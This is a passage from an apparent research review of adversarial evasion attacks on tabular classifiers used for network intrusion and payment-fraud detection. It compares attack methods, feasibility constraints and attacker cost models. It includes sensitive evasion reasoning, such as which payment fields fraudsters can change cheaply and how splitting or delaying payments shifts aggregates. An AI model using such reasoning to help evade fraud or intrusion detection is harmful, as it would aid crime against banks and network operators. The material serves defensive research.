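3. Adjust the probabilities to raise the expected loss, allowing for the penalty, and clip any value that leaves its permitted range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Draw real records from the final probabilities and test them on the detector.

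Impossible mixtures of categories appear only during the search. As with OMPGS, misleading gradients can make the attack fail but can't produce a false success, because the last step uses whole categories. The number of passes through the detector depends on the number of rounds and noise samples, so a larger budget doesn't make the attack slower.

### Results on intrusion logs

Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with simpler searches on an LSTM trained on the IPS data. These searches first pick as many features as the budget allows, ranking them by trying replacements or by gradient size. They then choose new values for those features, either greedily or by trying every combination. The table gives the success rate and the average time per attack.

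| Attack | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAA | 67.6%, 14 s | 80.5%, 14 s | 88.4%, 13 s | 96.6%, 15 s |
| Greedy, ranked by trial | 66.1%, 35 s | 71.3%, 38 s | 79.4%, 40 s | 91.2%, 43 s |
| Greedy, ranked by gradient | 41.5%, 2 s | 63.7%, 2 s | 70.8%, 3 s | 82.4%, 5 s |
| All combinations, ranked by trial | 66.1%, 39 s | 81.2%, 2,028 s | over 10 hours | over 10 hours |

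With two changes, PCAA nearly matched exhaustive search in under a hundredth of the time. The exhaustive search tried about 1.2 million pairs of values at roughly 600 per second. With three changes, it would have to try 1.3 billion combinations, which would take about 25 days per record.

The one-change results also show that a single gradient can be a poor guide to which feature to change. Ranking features by trial succeeded on 66.1% of records, but ranking them by the gradient at the original record succeeded on only 41.5%. The gradient evidently pointed to the wrong feature for about a quarter of the records. PCAA also uses gradients, but it recomputes them at many mixtures as the probabilities shift and doesn't have this weakness.

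However, PCAA's rate of 67.6% is slightly higher than should be possible with one change, because the search it is compared with tries every single replacement. One possible explanation is that the search keeps only the record with the highest loss, which the detector may still classify correctly. If the correct label scores 0.40 and the other two score 0.30 each, the detector is still right, yet its loss is higher than when the correct label scores 0.45 and a wrong one scores 0.50. PCAA gets credit if any of its samples is misclassified, so the comparison favours it a little.

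The rule for counting successes favors the attack. Xu and colleagues drew 100 records for each value of ζ and counted a success if any one of them stayed within the budget and fooled the detector. If each draw had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 100 draws would succeed 63% of the time, and trying five values of ζ would raise this to 99%. The rule is reasonable for an attacker with white-box access, who can test every draw in private. It would overstate the threat from someone who has to submit draws to the real detector and may be caught after a few failures.

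Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that most draws are alike. They plotted the final probabilities for nine features, three at each of three budgets, and in every case one category was far more likely than the rest. This suggests that a single draw may succeed much more often than 1% of the time, but they don't report that rate.

The greedy searches in this comparison are also weaker than the best available. Unlike FSGS, they fix their choice of features at the start. Xu and colleagues also did not test FEAT, which reached 92% in 0.28 seconds when Bao and colleagues allowed it five changes. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the hardware and trained models differ, and they don't establish that PCAA is better for attacking a single record. PCAA has a clearer advantage in producing attacks for many records at once, which is useful for adversarial training.

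PCAA needs white-box access because it computes gradients through the detector to its inputs. It can't be used directly on decision trees, which have no such gradient. The doubts about FEAT's IPS results also apply to PCAA's, since it is unclear which substitutions are possible and which wrong labels would help an intruder.

### Records that mix numbers and categories

An attacker may be able to change a payment record's amount as well as its categories, and the best choice of one can depend on the other. For example, a merchant code that looks harmless on a €20 purchase may look suspicious on a €900 one. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-Attack, which chooses both together. M-Attack treats categories in the same way as PCAA.

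M-Attack limits the total size of the numerical changes, the number of changed categories, and how unusual the combination of changes is. In each round, it computes the gradient with respect to the numbers and the category probabilities, then updates both. The numerical step changes only the field where it raises the loss most, which keeps the number of altered fields small. If the total numerical change exceeds its limit, M-Attack moves the numbers back to the nearest point within it. After the last round, it draws several sets of categories and keeps the best.

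The limit on unusual combinations uses a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how fields vary together in clean data. If payment amounts and delivery charges have a correlation of 0.8, raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of about 1.1, but raising one and lowering the other gives 10. The calculation can include one-hot columns in the same way, so it also covers links between numbers and categories. Xu, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a loan application that lists an 18-year-old as a parent. Few real applicants fit that description, so a reviewer or an anomaly detector might reject the application.

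The distance calculation requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible here because each group of one-hot columns always adds up to one. M-Attack avoids this problem by keeping only the directions in which clean records vary most. However, the ordinary distance penalises changes most heavily in the directions where clean records vary least, which M-Attack discards. The columns for rare categories vary little, so switching to a rare category may avoid much of the penalty if M-Attack discards too many directions.

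Xu, Jiang and colleagues tested M-Attack on three datasets, which covered online payments, loan defaults and clicks on advertisements. The payments came from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset from which they used 108 numerical and 32 categorical features. They compared M-Attack with two-stage methods, which change the numbers first and then the categories. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was right before it and wrong afterwards, and the altered record passed an anomaly check that would reject the least typical 10% of clean records. M-Attack succeeded more often than the two-stage methods on the payments and the advertisements, and all the methods did well on the loans.

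A separate comparison on 100 records from each dataset supports changing both kinds of field together. When different attacks produced equally unusual records, those from M-Attack gave the classifier the highest average loss, and its advantage was largest when the records had to look most typical. The classifier was a small neural network, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues left tree-based models for later work. They also dropped every categorical feature with more than 50 categories, which are the features where rare categories are most likely to be a problem.

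### Later gradient attacks

Many gradient attacks on tables with both numerical and categorical data change few categorical values. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compared standard methods on several datasets, including Adult, where 99 of the 105 encoded columns are categorical. Some attacks changed 72% to 99% of the numerical columns but no more than 1% of the categorical ones. PGD, which takes repeated small gradient steps, was the only method that did not mainly change numerical columns. Attacks that alter the encoded columns can produce invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the columns for a field called State should contain only zeros and a single one, but their values reached 247,739.

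Forcing each group of columns back to a single category solves the second problem but can make the first worse. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network on IEEE-CIS with CAPGD, a gradient method designed for tables. Without any correction, none of the altered payments that changed the network's answer were valid. When they set the largest entry in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0 after every step, an average of 93.7 payments were both valid and misclassified. Freezing the fields that a fraudster couldn't control reduced this to 4.3. On Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments, the three figures were 0, 17 and 13.

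The valid attacks probably changed only the numerical fields. The budget allowed each encoded value to move by at most 0.1, so choosing the category with the largest value would always restore the original. The experiment therefore gives little information about what an attacker could achieve by changing a card type or product code. PCAA and M-Attack avoid this problem because they can shift probability all the way from one category to another.

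In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested gradient attacks on intrusion detectors, but they kept only the numerical fields of their two network datasets, so their attacks did not change any categories. They trained a substitute model to imitate each detector's scores, prepared the attacks on the substitute, and tried them on the detector. This usually worked better than random noise of the same size. They didn't check whether real traffic could produce the altered values, so they claim only to have found weaknesses in the models.

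Comparing gradient attacks with random noise is a useful control that many studies omit. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) limited its attacks to fields that could change and measured how well three models still ranked borrowers by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gradient attacks lowered a logistic regression's score from 0.904 to 0.862. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random entries to extreme values, left the three models with scores between 0.855 and 0.864. The gradients may have added little there, although this kind of noise can make much larger changes to the entries it replaces.

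*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a declared type and a set of permitted values for every field. Its gradient method, TabPGD, keeps each field within its permitted values and limits the number and size of the changes. A second stage repairs the record to fit relationships between fields that a program has found in the data. Like PCAA, *CaFA* assumes white-box access to a neural network.

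### Generating whole records

Another approach uses a model of what real records look like. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, the attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a short vector and reconstructs it. For the Adult dataset, the vector has 16 numbers. The attack uses gradients to adjust the vector until the reconstructed record fools the classifier. The reconstruction uses the most probable category for each categorical field.

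The table compares this attack with PGD on a standard neural network. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that a statistical test did not mark as outliers.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Outliers | Success after outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | PGD | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Adult | Autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | PGD | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
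| Phishing | Autoencoder | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German credit | Autoencoder | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The autoencoder does well on the phishing data, which describe websites using 57 numerical and 29 categorical features. It does badly on German credit, which has only 1,000 records to learn from. The outlier test also favours the autoencoder, because it measures how unusual a record is in the autoencoder's own compressed space. A bank with a different anomaly detector might reach different conclusions.

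In practice, the autoencoder also alters records even when the attack adds nothing. On German credit, it reconstructs about 74% of categorical values correctly, so it changes nearly three of the 11 categorical fields in an average record before the attack begins. On Adult, where it is about 98.6% accurate, it changes an average of only 0.1 categorical fields per record. An attacker who can alter only one or two fields would need to add a strict limit on changes.

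Similar methods are appearing in research on explaining decisions. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan application. It adjusts numbers directly and uses Gumbel-Softmax for categories, much as M-Attack does. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) combines Gumbel-Softmax with a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies diffusion to intrusion records, with separate noise processes for numbers and categories. Explaining what would have made a hostile connection look harmless also describes a possible evasion attack, although an intruder may not be able to produce the traffic described.

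## The view that network rules decide what an intruder can change

An intruder sends packets, which a separate program groups into connections. The program then computes each connection's fields and passes the finished row to the detector. Most published attacks edit the finished row. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) point out that an intruder could do this only by taking over the part of the system that computes the fields. Anyone with that much control could avoid an alarm by simpler means.

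A success rate measured on table rows shows that the model gives wrong answers for some rows, but not that any traffic would produce those rows or that the traffic would still do harm. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* tested the output of standard attack algorithms for consistency and found that a large proportion of the altered records were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks.

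### What an intruder can know

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker's position using five elements of the target system. They assume the intruder already controls at least one machine in the network and wants to stay there undetected.

| Element | What the attacker might have | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Access to read or alter the data behind the model | Unlikely, because the organisation or vendor guards it |
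| Feature set | Knowledge of the fields that the detector reads | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is not |
| Detection model | Knowledge of the trained model's parameters | Unlikely |
| Oracle | Feedback from the detector on chosen traffic | Limited at best, unless the attacker can buy the same product |
| Manipulation depth | The ability to change traffic, or to change the row itself | Changing traffic is realistic, changing the row is not |

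An attacker can realistically know some of a detector's features, because all detectors read packets or summaries of them. An expert can guess, for example, that a detector uses the duration of a connection. The exact list of features is harder to obtain. Even a stolen training set may not reveal it, since some systems store raw packets and compute the features later.

Intruders can't easily find out whether they were detected, because an intrusion detector sends its alerts only to an administrator. If the detector is linked to a system that blocks traffic automatically, an intruder may learn something from the blocking, but only if they know about the link. An intruder who buys the same commercial product can run unlimited private tests, although the target may have configured its copy differently. Every test on the real network adds suspicious traffic that another defence could detect.

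Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attack most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. In their survey of attacks published up to March 2021, few change the traffic itself. FEAT, the fast search described earlier, needs white-box access and direct control of the row.

Evasion attacks had become little more practical by 2026, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026). They reviewed work from 2022 onwards and found three approaches with some practical promise. An intruder can add random padding to packets without any feedback from the detector, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. An intruder can also try to infer the detector's behaviour from response times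 and processor load, but these vary for unrelated reasons too. Finally, an intruder can train a substitute model, but the example in the review assumes access to half of the target's training data.

They also tested how quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They prepared white-box attacks on three detectors, retrained the detectors on another day of traffic, and tried attacks based on the old gradients. All three recovered to more than 90% accuracy. This result conflicts with the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, in which attacks prepared on a substitute model worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge. Small changes that barely cross one model's decision boundary are probably more fragile than changes that make a file closely resemble harmless ones. An intruder's ignorance of the model is therefore an uncertain protection, and the limits on what traffic can do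 support this view more strongly.

### From packets to table rows

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes these limits. Let z be the original traffic and φ the program that computes features from it, so the detector's input is x = φ(z). In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the detector misclassify x + δ. A problem-space attacker has to find a change T to the traffic itself, which makes the detector's input φ(T(z)).

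If φ had an inverse, the attacker could compute the best row and convert it back into packets. It usually has none. Many different streams of packets give the same row, and some rows correspond to no packets at all. The attacker has to search among possible changes to the traffic instead, under four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker is able to make, such as adding padding or delays.
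- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered traffic still does what the attacker needs, as judged by a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the traffic would find it realistic.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives any processing before the detector, such as a filter that strips out padding.

Obeying these constraints usually changes fields that the attacker did not want to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write their total effect as η, so the detector's input is x + δ + η. Suppose an intruder sends ten packets of 100 bytes each and wants to raise the maximum packet size to 600 bytes. Padding one packet does this, but it also raises the total from 1,000 bytes to 1,500, the mean from 100 to 150 and the standard deviation from 0 to 150. Such side effects do not follow any gradient, so they may help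 the evasion or ruin it.

Two theorems connect the feature space and the problem space. The first shows that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the rules that real traffic imposes on the row. The second shows that the existence of a feature-space attack is also sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the row by some valid change to the traffic.

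Images nearly meet the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but network records generally do not. An attack that succeeds in feature space on a network record therefore shows only that a real attack has not been ruled out. However, if some fields meet the condition, an attacker can limit the search to changes in those fields.

The theory is consistent with real attacks being common. Pierazzi and colleagues used it to design an attack on a detector of malicious Android apps that transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They generated thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes each on average. Apps suit this kind of attack because extra code can sit beside the malicious code without interfering with it. A network connection has only one protocol and one final state, so an intruder can't keep the old value and add a harmless one.

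### Which fields an intruder controls

How much of a network record an intruder can change depends on who or what determines each field.

| Field | What determines it | What happens if the intruder changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The sender, but the target program has to support it | A web server that listens only on TCP ignores UDP packets |
| Service or destination port | Which program the target runs on which port | The traffic reaches a different program or none |
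| Connection flag | The packets from both sides together | The connection has to take a different course |
| TCP flags on outgoing packets | The sender | Some flags open, close or abort the connection, while others have little effect |
| Size and timing of replies | The machine that answers | The intruder can influence them only through the requests |
| Counts and rates over many connections | All the traffic in the period, including other people's | The intruder has to send or withhold many connections |

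TCP flags are control bits in a packet's header, unlike the connection flag, which summarises a whole exchange. Setting the SYN bit requests a new connection, and setting RST aborts one. Setting PSH tells the receiver to pass data on promptly, so a sender has more freedom with it. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that receivers discard packets with inaccurate headers. This rules out careless edits, but a sender can set an optional bit and still produce a correct header.

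elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, turn this kind of reasoning into a number between 0 and 1 for each field. The score is the geometric mean of five components:

1. whether the field identifies a protocol, address, port, service or connection state
2. how many values it can take
3. how many other fields it is correlated with
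4. whether it describes replies or other connections, which the attacker can't reach directly
5. whether changing it means altering the whole flow of packets, as for an average.

If any component is zero, the whole score is zero. The first component is zero for every protocol, port, service and state field, so the main categorical fields of a connection count as ones an intruder cannot change.

In UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network connections, 25 of the 47 fields score zero. In a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another public dataset, 38 of the 88 fields do. More than a third of the fields in each dataset still fall in the most changeable class, with a score of at least 0.87. These include timing fields, such as the longest gap between the client's packets, because an intruder can easily add a delay.

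The low scores for categories depend on the judgement in the first component, because having few possible values lowers a score only slightly on its own. A yes-or-no field gets 0.5 for its number of values, but if the other four components are 1, its score is 0.5^(1/5), or just over 0.87, which puts it in the most changeable class. If the judgement about a port or service is wrong for a particular intrusion, the other components will not correct it.

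### Relabelling a SYN flood

A SYN flood shows how network rules can prevent a change that looks trivial in a table. To open a normal TCP connection, a client sends a SYN packet, the server replies, and the client confirms. The server reserves memory while it waits for the confirmation. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends many SYN packets and never confirms, so the reserved memory fills up. The server then can't accept genuine users, and further requests get no reply. NSL-KDD gives these unanswered requests the flag S0.

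Suppose a detector recognises SYN flood records largely by their S0 flag. A search algorithm can switch the label to "harmless" by changing S0 to SF, the code for a connection that opened and closed normally. Only one feature changes, so the l0 distance is 1. To produce an SF record in real traffic, the attacker would have to receive the server's reply, confirm the connection and later close it. The server would then release the memory it had reserved for the connection, so an attacker who did this for every request would no longer be running a SYN flood.

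The flag is also linked to other fields. NSL-KDD has four fields for the share of recent connections with SYN errors, which include S0. Two cover connections in the last two seconds to the same machine or the same service, and the other two cover the last 100 connections to the machine.

If a server receives 40 requests in two seconds, all with flag S0, its error rate is 1.00. Completing one connection lowers the rate to 39/40, or about 0.98. To lower it to 0.10, the attacker must complete 36 of the 40, which leaves only four requests that still contribute to the flood. The attacker could instead keep all 40 and add 360 normal connections, but the connection count would rise from 40 to 400, which could itself reveal the flood. Sending the requests more slowly would lower the count, but it would also give the server more time to release memory and wouldn't necessarily lower the rates over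 the last 100 connections.

The flood is a particularly good example for this view because the missing handshake causes the damage. The flag matters less in other intrusions. An intruder who guesses passwords over completed connections may already have SF on every record. An intruder scanning for ports that answer can complete the handshake on an open port and still learn that it is open. A rule that forbids changing S0 to SF is therefore correct for the flood but wrong for the scan.

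### Valid records and working attacks

*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a systematic review of 98 publications, defines two properties that the altered flood record can lack. An example has *validity* if it obeys the rules of the domain and the structure of the data, and *coherence* if it also obeys the rules of its own class of attack. A record marked SF that leaves every error rate unchanged may be invalid because its fields contradict one another. If the algorithm also corrects the rates, the record may become valid, but it lacks coherence because it describes ordinary traffic.

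Vitorino and colleagues illustrate both requirements with Slowloris, an attack that occupies a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the intruder sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that has been silent for 30 seconds. They consider three altered records:

| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | Valid and still harmful |
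| 18 s | 32 s | Valid but harmless, because the server closes the connection |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

All three might fool a detector, but only the first could help an intruder. By the same reasoning, the categories in this example (protocol, connection flag and port) have to stay the same, since a flow that switches from TCP to another protocol can't keep the server's connections occupied.

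Vitorino and colleagues list 26 attack methods that researchers have used on intrusion detectors and judge that only five could respect such constraints. Two of the five come from image research and were included because they change few fields, but they set new values freely and so would produce realistic traffic mainly by chance. Another, DoSBoundary, needs an expert to specify how each field may change, whereas A2PM learns a pattern of permitted changes for each field from the data.

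Vitorino and colleagues define coherence partly by the characteristics that distinguish one class from another, which are the same characteristics a detector uses. Suppose every recorded example of an intrusion comes from a tool that sends 64-byte packets. Packet size then distinguishes the class perfectly in the data, but the intrusion might work just as well with 80-byte packets. If so, a test that keeps packet size fixed would miss an easy evasion. The Polymorphic attack, another of the five attacks, carries this risk because it leaves the most distinctive features of each class unchanged. It is better to test whether the altered traffic still carries out the intrusion than whether it resembles past examples, but this requires running the intrusion.

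### The reply from worst-case testers

Researchers who test detectors without network rules can accept much of this view and add the rules to their search as a filter. The filter would reject any candidate record that marks a SYN flood as SF.

However, a simple filter can interfere with greedy search. Suppose a search has to change both the protocol and the service to reach a valid record. Changing either one alone gives an invalid combination, so if the filter rejects each invalid step, the search never reaches the pair. The tester has to change linked fields together or check validity only at the end. Otherwise, the rules may appear to protect the detector when the attack failed only because the search was poor.

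Some researchers use only partial rules. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests detectors by moving the changeable features of an attack part of the way towards the average for harmless traffic. An ε of 0.2 moves each of these features 20% of the way. Simple averaging can produce impossible values, such as a fractional number of packets, so the paper adds constraints, but it acknowledges that they don't guarantee traffic that an attacker could send. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can't measure a real intruder's success rate or be used on categorical fields.

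The necessary condition that Pierazzi and colleagues proved formalizes the earlier argument for testing without rules. As with that argument, the guarantee fails if the tester adds a rule that some real attack could break.

A perturbation budget can be such a rule. In the earlier example, padding one packet changed the maximum, total, mean and standard deviation of the packet sizes. A budget of three fields would exclude that attack, so a detector that withstands every change to three fields could still fail against it. Pierazzi and colleagues consider limits on the size of feature changes less relevant in the problem space, where an attacker cares about keeping the attack working. Tests with a small budget can thus include values that a real intruder could not write, while leaving out real attacks that change more fields at once than the budget allows.

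Incomplete rules can make a test overstate or understate the threat. If the rules list what traffic can't do, a missing rule lets the search produce impossible records, and the test overstates the threat. If they list what an intruder can do, the test misses every attack that depends on an omitted action. For example, a test that allows only padding and delays doesn't cover an intruder who splits one connection into several.

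The score by elShehaby and Matrawy gives every port a zero. This makes sense for the destination port when an intruder has to reach a particular program on someone else's server. But the client usually chooses its own source port, and an intruder who controls both an infected machine and the server it reports to can choose the destination port as well. In their review of practical attacks, elShehaby and Matrawy describe one that alters ports, packet lengths and timestamps.

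When an infected machine contacts the intruder's own server, the intruder controls both ends of the connection and so writes the replies too. The score, however, treats the size and timing of replies as difficult or impossible for an attacker to alter. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the intruder has this kind of foothold inside the network. Debicha studies botnets (groups of infected machines under common control) and considers the practical constraints on real traffic. He concludes that evasion is still entirely possible.

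Rules about what a protocol permits hold for every intruder, so a tester can apply them with some confidence. But which fields an intruder controls depends on the intrusion and on who runs the machine at the other end, so a single list of controllable fields for a whole dataset will be wrong for some records.

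## The view that cost and profit decide what a fraudster will change

Network rules prevent a SYN flood from producing records of normal connections, but few such rules apply to card payments. A stolen card may work from a phone or a laptop, at most online shops and at any hour, so most combinations of device, shop and hour could occur in a real payment. Some combinations take more money and effort to produce than others. Kireev and colleagues therefore argue that a test of a fraud detector should measure what an attack costs and what the fraud earns.

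The number of changed fields is a poor substitute for cost. Kireev and colleagues estimate that a fraudster can change the device type for 10 cents and the email domain for 20 cents, but that getting a different type of card costs about $20. Changing the device and the email therefore costs 30 cents, while changing the device and the card costs $20.10, but both attacks have an l0 distance of 2. A perturbation budget of 1 would exclude the 30-cent attack but include changing only the card, which costs about $20.

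The visibility of a change doesn't measure its threat either. A change from $200 to $2,000 is easy to see, but if the payment goes through, the fraudster earns ten times as much. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that investigators look at only the few payments that seem most suspicious, so a fraudster who passes the automatic checks usually doesn't have to fool a person. The cardholder may notice the payment later, but by then the goods may be gone.

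### Spending limits and profit

Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed spending limit, ε, and looks for a possible record x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where F is the detector's decision, y is the correct label and c is the cost of turning x into x′. Their attack method assumes that this cost is the sum of a separate price for each changed field. The price can depend on both the old and the new value, so a change in one direction can cost more than the reverse. If every change cost 1, c would equal the l0 distance, which makes the perturbation budget a special case of a spending limit.

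A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain, g, which is what the fraud earns if it succeeds. The utility of an attack is its profit, and it has to reach a minimum, τ:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as requiring c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. Each record then has its own spending limit. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 would spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 payment, but nothing on a $40 one.

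In an invented example, a detector gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.80 and blocks any payment that scores 0.50 or more. The fraudster can make three changes, and their effects on the score are additive.

| Change | Price | Fall in score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different device | $1 | 0.10 | 0.1000 |
| Different delivery address | $20 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Older customer account at the shop | $150 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |

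The first two changes together cost $21 and lower the score to 0.45, so the payment passes. The fraudster makes a profit of $179 if the fraud is worth $200, but loses $6 if it is worth $15. The device change alone would be affordable, but it leaves the score at 0.70, so the detector still blocks the payment.

The older account would also be enough on its own, but it costs $150. An attack that minimises the number of changed fields would use it, reducing the profit on the $200 fraud to $50.

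### Searching for the cheapest attack

Kireev and colleagues treat each change to a field as a step in a graph, as in the A* attack described earlier. They set the length of each step to the price of that change, so the cheapest attack is the shortest route to any record that the detector gets wrong.

Uniform-cost search examines records in order of their total cost. In the example, it tries changing the device for $1, the address for $20 and then both for $21, where it stops. Given the changes and prices that the tester has listed, no cheaper attack can exist, because the search has already examined every cheaper record. Numerical fields need a grid of permitted values, so the search can miss a cheaper attack between two grid points.

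The search becomes slow when there are many cheap combinations, so Kireev and colleagues mainly use a faster method called Universal Greedy. At each step, it makes the change that moves the detector's score furthest per dollar. Here it would change the device and then the address, which is the cheapest attack. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest attack. If the new address alone had been enough, Universal Greedy would still have changed the device first and spent $21 instead of $20.

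This overspending was usually small on IEEE-CIS, the public payment dataset. The median attack by Universal Greedy cost the same as the cheapest one, and the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum. A few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum, so the method could make some profitable frauds look unprofitable.

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, the 2018 paper whose approach Kireev and colleagues build on, finds attacks with an A* search guided by an estimate of the remaining cost. Multiplying that estimate by 5 makes the search faster and still guarantees that the attack costs at most five times the minimum. In a test on a detector of automated Twitter accounts, this cut the running time about a thousandfold, and every attack that only had to change the label still had the lowest possible cost.

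### Prices and results

Kireev and colleagues tested their attacks on three datasets. They based some prices on darknet market listings from the time and made up others for illustration.

| Dataset | Size | Gain | Examples of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | about 600,000 payments | Amount of the payment | Device $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 |
| HomeCredit | about 300,000 loan applicants | Amount of the loan | Hour of application $0.10, phone details $10, car ownership $100, education $1,000 |
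| TwitterBot | over 3,400 accounts | Number of followers | Likes per tweet $0.025, number of tweets $2 |

The cost of a change need not be proportional to its size. In HomeCredit, an applicant can raise a credit score by paying someone with a perfect score to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

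They attacked three types of classifier: logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The following success rates are for Universal Greedy, averaged over the three types.

| Dataset | Lower spending limit | Higher spending limit | Attack must at least break even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
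| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

The TwitterBot results are the best evidence for this view. With $1,000 to spend on each account, the attacker could disguise 80% of the accounts, but doing so was profitable for only 22%. A test with a fixed spending limit would greatly overstate the threat from an attacker who wants a profit.

The payment results are less favourable to a defender. A $10 limit rules out a new card, so the 45% success rate under that limit comes entirely from changes to the device and email, which cost at most 30 cents. Requiring the attack to break even made almost no difference compared with the $30 limit, because most payments were worth more than the changes needed to disguise them. If these prices are roughly right, the cost of an attack protects very few payments in this dataset.

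The 68.2% figure is probably wrong. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 limit already allows everything an unlimited attacker could do. When Kireev and colleagues ran wider searches with no cost limit, keeping 10 or 100 candidate records at each step, the success rates were 56.0% and 56.5%.

The averages also hide big differences between the classifiers. On IEEE-CIS, close to 100% of the attacks against TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The profit mostly reflects the size of the payments, since the changes cost so little.

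In a further experiment, Kireev and colleagues also let the attacker change the payment amount. They charged the attacker $1 for each extra dollar, so a larger payment could help with evasion but could not increase the profit. This option made little difference to undefended models.

### Who controls the fields of a payment

The prices above cover only three fields. Lunghi and colleagues divide all the fields of a payment into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster can't see. The division depends on who supplies each value.

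| Field | What supplies it | What a fraudster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The buyer | Choose it, though a smaller payment earns less |
| Merchant and merchant code | The buyer picks a shop, which already has its code | Use a different kind of shop, if it sells something worth taking |
| Time | The buyer | Wait, at the risk that the owner cancels the card |
| Device, network and apparent location | The buyer's equipment and software | Change them cheaply |
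| Email and delivery address | The buyer | Give other details, as long as the goods still arrive |
| Card type and issuer | The bank that issued the card | Use another card |
| Card history | The owner's earlier payments | Nothing, and usually can't see it |
| Aggregate features | The bank or payment processor | Influence them only by making payments or switching cards |

A fraudster could learn a card's history by infecting the owner's device with malware, but this is much harder than stealing the card details. Lunghi and colleagues therefore assume that most fraudsters don't know the history. They cite earlier work that found that the first fraud on a stolen card seems unrelated to how its owner had used it.

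Switching cards changes many fields at once. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) replace all the card's details with those of another card from their data, because the fields depend on one another. For example, the results of security-code checks vary between issuers. Kireev and colleagues change only the card type and treat it as independent of the other fields. Some of their $20 attacks may therefore combine a new card type with the old card's details.

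### How one payment changes several aggregates

A fraudster who makes one more payment on a card changes every aggregate that includes it. In another invented example, a cardholder has made payments of $20, $30, $40 and $30 in the past week. The bank computes four aggregates over the past seven days, counting the current payment.

| What the fraudster does | Number of payments | Total | Average | Largest |
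|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | $120 | $30 | $40 |
| Pays $180 | 5 | $300 | $60 | $180 |
| Pays $80 instead | 5 | $200 | $40 | $80 |
| Makes two payments of $90 | 6 | $300 | $50 | $90 |
| Waits a week, then pays $180 | 1 | $180 | $180 | $180 |

Splitting the payment lowers the average and the largest amount, but raises the count. Waiting lowers the count and makes the average much more unusual. The last row assumes that the owner doesn't use the card in the meantime, which the fraudster can't control. Banks often add other columns, such as how far the amount is from the card's usual spending, and these change too.

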